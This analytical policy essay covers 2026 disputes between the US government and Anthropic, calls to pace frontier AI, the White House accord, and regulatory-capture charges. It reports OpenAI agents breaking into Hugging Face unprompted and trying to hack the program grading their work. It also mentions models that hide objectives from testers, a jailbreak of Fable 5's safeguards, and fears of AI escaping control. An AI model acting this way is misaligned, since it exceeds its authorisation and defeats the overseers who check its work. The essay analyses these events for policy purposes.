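Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

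Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

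OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, dismissed its protections as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

Trump and Hegseth's posts fit the theory of securitization better than the June order does. Both men publicly named a threat to American lives and imposed exceptional measures at once. The formal finding followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had written the day before. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

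### The government's case

The government's main argument was that Congress makes the law, and an elected president and his appointees decide how the armed forces act within it. A company that adds its own limits gains some control over military decisions without anyone having voted for it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that the Pentagon faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable concern even for people who like Anthropic's two limits, because another company might choose limits they dislike.

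Michael also described practical problems. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that they could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but a commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

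His memo went further and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that the company could reach a model already running on military systems. Their remaining concern was that training lets a developer shape what a model will refuse to do before handing it over, and that nobody can fully inspect the result. The Pentagon tests each new version, but tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual conditions. Anthropic couldn't easily dismiss this concern, because its own researchers warn that models may hide their objectives from testers.

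All this is a decent case for not buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But it only weakly supports Hegseth's announcement, which would have stopped even a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two rulings

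Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
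| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation and related agency bans | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised its work. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

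The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was at war with Iran. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

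In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority read "manipulate" to mean simply controlling something skilfully. The majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading could lead to ordinary licence terms being treated as a security threat.

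Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the same point. She thought Congress was concerned with people who subvert a system by deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone.

The majority also relied on evidence that Lin had found unconvincing. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Lin's ruling describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic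 had worked with the government to fix the problem.

The courts differed most sharply over motive, which matters because the Constitution lets the government refuse a supplier's terms but not punish a critic. The Washington majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Lin's account is more convincing, because Michael gave the company's conduct in the press as one of his reasons, though the government could point out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty until he refused the clause.

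Neither law prevented officials from acting first and justifying their actions later. The Pentagon skipped the notice that the 2018 law requires before it excludes a supplier, but the Washington court treated the omission as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had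 reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's own warnings have become arguments against it. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the threats frontier models pose when it urged the court to reject the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Amodei had told the Pentagon much the same about using Claude in autonomous weapons to argue for limits on the military's use of the model, but Katsas treated it as a reason to distrust the supplier. OpenAI's and Google's models are unpredictable too, so by this reasoning Hegseth could have designated either company if it had refused his terms.

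### Whether arms-race reasoning lowered military standards

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about who should decide when a model is reliable enough for war, but said much less about how reliable it would have to be. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that engineers in older fields had a good way to determine the required reliability, and that AI developers are discarding it.

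The method begins with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War, thought society should set the threshold through democratic institutions and engineers should measure the risk. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over both jobs, and of justifying weaker standards by citing a supposed race with China and speculative fears of extinction. Their example is the "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They object that Google DeepMind uses the term when setting targets for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody has specified.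 Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design, and no test could certify vehicles in general.

The strictest level on a standard engineering scale allows a safety system to fail no more than once in 10,000 times that it is needed. If a system failed exactly that often, the chance of 30,000 successes in a row would be:

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

Testers would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions resembling real use, to be 95% confident that the system met the standard. A soldier needs to know that a model will succeed every time, and the British institute's ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack couldn't show that.

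The Pentagon's actions give some support to Khlaaf and West's claim. Its Task Force Lima, set up to evaluate generative AI, tested general capabilities and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". When Anthropic raised doubts the next month about Claude's reliability in weapons, he answered that other suppliers hadn't raised them, which is not evidence that the model was safe to use.

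But most of Khlaaf and West's evidence concerns terms and procedures. They don't identify a weapon that the Pentagon accepted with a failure rate it would once have rejected. When they wrote, a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 still required realistic testing and senior review for autonomous weapons. Their argument is stronger for software that only advises people, such as a model that suggests targets, because the directive was written for weapons.

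The 2026 dispute also complicates the blame Khlaaf and West place on AI safety organisations, since a company founded by safety researchers asked for the stricter limit and the government rejected it. They could reply that Anthropic was still a technology company deciding for itself how much risk was acceptable. They would prefer elected representatives and regulators to set the threshold, and neither Anthropic's red lines nor Hegseth's clause was set that way.

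### The June order and the deemed-export rule

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had more safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group. Lutnick's letter requiring a licence for foreign users arrived on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone but left older ones such as Opus 4.8 running. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Fable 5 returned to the public that day.

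The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India, since the colleague could take the knowledge home. The rule exempts permanent residents and certain refugees. Companies that make jet engines or chips have long complied by checking the nationality of the few people who work on controlled projects.

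Anthropic couldn't check its customers' citizenship in an afternoon, because an email address and a bank card don't reveal it. Many businesses had also built Claude into their own products, so a request might come from a company's server with no sign of who had typed it, or from an unsupervised automated agent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies could breach the rule just by letting foreign employees use tools that pass their questions to a restricted model. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to guess which users were foreign nationals.

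It is unclear whether the rule applied. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. The user receives answers, most of which have nothing to do with controlled technology. The government could reply that a model able to write attack software gives its user a dangerous capability wherever the server is, but that argument supports passing a new law as much as it supports reading the existing one broadly.

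Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* says the department probably used a power under the 2018 export control act to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The power concerns activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used it to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but they had not previously used it to cover every foreigner. The reported worry about Fable 5 was hacking, which fits awkwardly with the power's focus on weapons of mass destruction.

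On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. This was one of the few arguments Legion could make, because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules on public notice and judicial review. The department withdrew the order a week later, and whether it had the authority to issue it was still unsettled in late July.

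### What set off the order

Anthropic called the technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards narrow and said that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. According to press reports that Rasser summarises, Amazon's security researchers found the technique and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. Lutnick's letter arrived after about a day of frantic discussion. The senior official who spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness" blamed the company's reaction instead. These accounts could all be partly true, but the government never published the evidence needed to judge how serious the flaw was.

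Some observers suspected retaliation over the Pentagon dispute, during which Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". The timing and the focus on a single company make this plausible. But White House officials had held friendly talks with Amodei in April about working together on Mythos, and the June complaint reportedly came from Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic did badly.

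Whatever the motive for the order, Anthropic's own actions had made it easier to defend. After the company held back Mythos Preview in April, the government didn't have to argue that this kind of model could be dangerous. Anthropic had then relied on safeguards to make Fable 5 suitable for the public, so it could not easily describe a way around them as minor.

The remedy still didn't match the danger, because a technique for bypassing safeguards works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could lawfully have kept the flawed model running for Americans. The order also applied equally to a hospital in Denmark and a military laboratory in Beijing, at a time when the administration was asking friendly countries to build on American AI. Foreign customers had reason to wonder whether they could depend on a product that Washington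 could cut off without explanation.

In June, the government acted against Anthropic under a law designed to keep sensitive goods away from foreigners. Anthropic therefore got none of the protections a safety law would normally provide: advance notice of which dangers matter and what evidence a regulator needs, the same test for every company, and a chance to answer the accusation.

### Rasser's proposal

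Rasser thinks the United States needs options between ignoring a dangerous model and shutting it down. He proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own funding and a standard process for checking claims like Amazon's. A new law would give the agency emergency powers that it could scale to the problem. Safeguards would protect it from industry capture, and allied countries could eventually recognise one another's reviews. The process would apply equally to OpenAI, Google, Amazon and any other developer of a comparable model.

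Such an agency might have found in June that Anthropic needed to fix only one safeguard, or it might have kept both models offline for longer. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having been right about the flaw. He expects critics to say that companies or politicians would capture the agency, and he replies that the current system is already captured if one company's unchecked claim can take another company's product off the market.

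Graded powers carry their own risk, because officials may use a mild restriction far more often than a drastic one. Rasser's agency would also need more independence than CAISI has had. Congress could require it to publish its reasons for each restriction, without details that would help an attacker, and to let the developer challenge those reasons in court.

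## Calls to slow down and the government's answer

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Two months later, Amodei (2026) pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents had also tried to hack the program grading their work.

People who argue that safety requires staying ahead had always said that a leader could use part of its lead to be more cautious. After the break-in, they had to decide whether it was time to do that and who would go first.

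### The employees' letter

By 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts their number at over 1,000. Pacing means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. The signers, quoted on Reece's blog (2026), wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight.

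They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The request was for the means to slow down, so an employee who thought AI was moving at about the right speed could sign it, which may help explain the number of signatures. It also avoids the usual objection about China, because no country loses its lead if all countries slow down together. But each country would need a way to check on the others, and the methods for that are still unfinished.

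The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with tentative proposals for American rules. The United States could adopt these rules without waiting for a treaty, but foreign developers would remain free to continue.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees and wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Since roughly the summer, he argued, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and this could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. He also feared what a more capable swarm could do. Within 6 to 12 months, he thought, one might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

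- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier developer gives outside testers the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- **Democratic coordination:** developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, probably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
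- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

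That estimate is a judgement, with no calculation behind it. A year would help a lot if the main problem is that safety staff have too little time to finish their tests before each launch, but much less if nobody knows how to detect a model that hides its objectives. Congress is also unlikely to pass a law and set up a regulator within the estimated 6 to 12 months. Amodei accepted that legislation takes time and wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

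In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition encourages recklessness but doubted that an industry whose leading company was about to sell shares should police itself.

### What the companies did alone

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk supported Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were being tested at the time, not serving customers.

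OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can stop without an agreement. But OpenAI later complained of a "real competitive cost", and said it was making such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals followed (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It may therefore be reluctant to pause again.

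On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor what a model was doing.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the two probabilities:

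1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity threshold would still cover a strong model trained on few chips. But it would not measure gains from longer reasoning, and a developer could get a misleadingly low score by testing on text the model had already seen. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and it has decided to publish its own scores over time.

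At the end of November, Amodei (2026) also returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

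Both companies therefore accepted outside evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry, but both want lasting limits on speed to apply to everyone. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because he thinks even the best safety practices at Anthropic are far from adequate.

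### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Trump rejected a slowdown. He had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes Trump's reply to Amodei's proposal: "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who holds that view has little reason to give up any part of a lead.

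On 29 September Trump nevertheless hosted executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the White House, where they signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) lists four undertakings. The companies promised to:

- introduce robust internal controls to monitor what their AI systems can do;
- create internal teams for this work;
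- cooperate with independent outside auditors;
- form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

The companies also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, so the accord addresses the summer's incidents. The accord also overlaps with the first of Amodei's steps, although an outside auditor may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. None of the four commitments concerns speed, so a company could keep all of them and still release models faster than before.

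Trump called the accord morally binding, but signing was voluntary. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force and that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The companies met administration officials again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which contains these deadlines:

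| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor the alignment of models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The committee is the weakest of these commitments, because each company only aims to hold the meeting and the members come from its own board. It may also change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have called most strongly for pacing, because Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can already halt a release. The promise to hire an auditor is firmer, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept it.

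### Two task forces

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said its main task is to make sure America continues to lead the world in AI.

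The Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in regulation, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). If that period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's last deadline. It may have begun later, since Trump's post gave no timetable.

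At its first meeting the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The administration had now put loss of control on an official agenda, though it still opposed slowing down. Lutnick had not included loss of control among the risks he listed when he renamed the American testing institute in 2025.

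Kupor told CNBC that the government wouldn't just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance. He also pointed to existing product-liability law as a way to hold developers responsible. But he opposed a general slowdown because it wouldn't stop America's adversaries (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

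The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes six functions. The task force will organise the department's enforcement work on AI, keep its investigations from conflicting, recommend priorities, and work with Clayton's group. It will also write guidance for prosecutors and take over a task force set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws.

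The memorandum lists the threats as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An AI system that breaks into a company without anyone intending it doesn't fit this list well, because American computer crime laws mostly punish people who act knowingly. The task force may do more to reduce safety regulation than to enforce it, since it inherited the job of fighting state laws and will advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may also have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation, and Bracewell expects this to slow them down.

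### Talks with China

Trump's September summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping produced the nearest thing to Amodei's third step. On 25 September, Axios and Reuters reported, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

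Amodei applauded the reporting channel. It wouldn't limit what either country builds, but it could be useful if an American AI system escaped control and attacked Chinese computers, because Beijing might otherwise mistake the accident for an act of war.

A limit would be much harder to negotiate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Cairo Review had predicted this reaction. Amodei gave Beijing some reason for suspicion, since he wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips while asking for its cooperation on safety.

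### Whether a lead can pay for a slowdown

Kupor and Amodei agree that the United States must not fall behind China, but only Amodei concludes that it should slow down. He argues that it can do so without falling behind if it keeps advanced chips from China, protects its models from theft and restricts unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

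If American developers slow down while Chinese developers continue at the old American speed, the extra time the Americans gain for safety work before losing their lead equals the length of that lead. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and cut their speed by half. After 24 months, the Americans have made what used to be 12 months of progress and the Chinese have made 24, so the lead is gone and the Americans have gained 12 extra months. A gentler slowdown would make the lead last longer, and a complete stop would end it sooner, but either would also gain 12 months in total.

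The result changes if China is slower. Let *a* and *c* be American and Chinese speed during the slowdown, as fractions of the old American speed, with *c* larger than *a*. A lead of *L* months then gains:

*L* × (1 − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*) months

If chip controls hold Chinese developers to three quarters of the old American speed, the same 12-month lead gives 12 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 24 extra months. Amodei's wish to combine pacing with chip controls therefore makes sense on its own terms. But if China moved at the old American pace, his "extra year or two" would still use up a lead of about that length.

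Nobody knows how far the United States is ahead of China in AI. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that pacing AI development need not threaten American dominance. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast on risks from AI, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. In that case the lead could be close to zero, and better security would have to come before any slowdown. But Chinese developers also learn a good deal from American models, so slowing American development might slow them down too.

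Kupor's objection is convincing against an open-ended halt by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a delay of a few months by a country that is a year ahead, and it doesn't apply to the international effort that the employees requested. Amodei's argument has a different problem. By his reasoning, American developers should speed up again when their lead is nearly gone, and AI systems will by then be more powerful than when the slowdown began. An agreement with China would solve that problem, but a reporting channel falls far short of an agreement.

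### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Wiblin gives them at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But a president who rejects binding rules can veto the bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

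| Chamber | Democrats, by Wiblin's count | Votes to override a veto | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 250 | 290 | 40 |
| Senate | 56 | 67 | 11 |

The last column optimistically assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a law should contain. Proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent testing of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. Lawmakers also haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei opposes a broad federal override because he regards his five elements as a minimum.

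Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to stop work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, the same figure the EU's AI Act uses. Developers also couldn't modify these systems during the pause, which, read literally, would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault.

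Kupor's objection also applies most clearly to this bill, which would stop American developers regardless of what China did. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Voters are more sympathetic to slowing AI development than the president is. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Owen Daniels of CSET suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. That framework covers child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property,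 censorship and education, so a bill that stayed within it would do little about loss of control.

Wiblin suggests several ways to work around a veto. Congress could put money for CAISI, the testing centre, into a bill that Trump can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they consider reckless. Committees could make AI company staff testify under oath about how much computing power current training runs use and whether their companies have hidden embarrassing test results.

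Some measures might attract enough Republicans to survive a veto. Wiblin's examples include security against the theft of model weights and stronger export controls, which would help preserve an American lead. He doesn't think a large enough majority yet supports rules that would use that lead to slow down, and he expects that creating one would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in.

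## Whether safety arguments serve the companies that make them

Wiblin gives tighter export controls and better protection for model weights as examples of measures that might survive a veto. Both would also help OpenAI and Anthropic against cheaper Chinese competitors. Critics doubt that this is a coincidence and accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

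### Three accusations

The critics' suspicion often combines three claims that need different evidence:

- The companies don't believe their own warnings.
- They believe the warnings but also profit from them.
- The rules they want would favour them whatever they believe.

A company's internal documents and the decisions that cost it money are the best evidence of whether it believes what it says. The public evidence mostly suggests that the companies are sincere. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. Many of them probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

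Profit can still influence a sincere belief, because people check a convenient conclusion less carefully than an inconvenient one. Signs of this would be a company changing its view of a danger when its commercial position changes, or warning about its rivals' products but not its own. OpenAI and Anthropic do fairly well on the second point, since both disclosed in July that their own models had broken into outside systems.

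Working out which companies a rule would favour does not require knowing whether the person who proposed it was honest. Suppose a law requires an annual audit that costs $20 million. Anthropic, with annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, would spend 0.03% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing.

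### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

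Safety arguments could plausibly benefit large AI companies through state regulation. State legislators know little about frontier models, so they depend on the people who build them for information, and a frightening account is likely to produce a law. If dozens of states write their own laws, a company with a large legal team can comply with all of them but a start-up with ten employees can't, which gives the large company an advantage even if it never sought one.

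But the charge doesn't fit the best-known state law that Anthropic had endorsed by then, California's SB 53. The law's main duties apply only to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year in revenue, so a ten-person start-up is exempt. State laws that burden ordinary businesses, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, mostly address other problems. Sacks would have a better case if he could show that fear of catastrophe had led states to pass broader laws than Anthropic asked for.

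Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks is a venture capitalist with a professional interest in what happens to start-ups, but that doesn't make him wrong.

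### Cheaper models from China

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a stronger commercial reason to want rules. In September the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), Chinese models have about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at lower prices. In July Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of AI systems. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

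OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may not be typical. Anthropic's revenue was also still growing fast, so cheap rivals weren't yet obviously hurting the company. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had to persuade investors that its advantage would last.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that July. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive who spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

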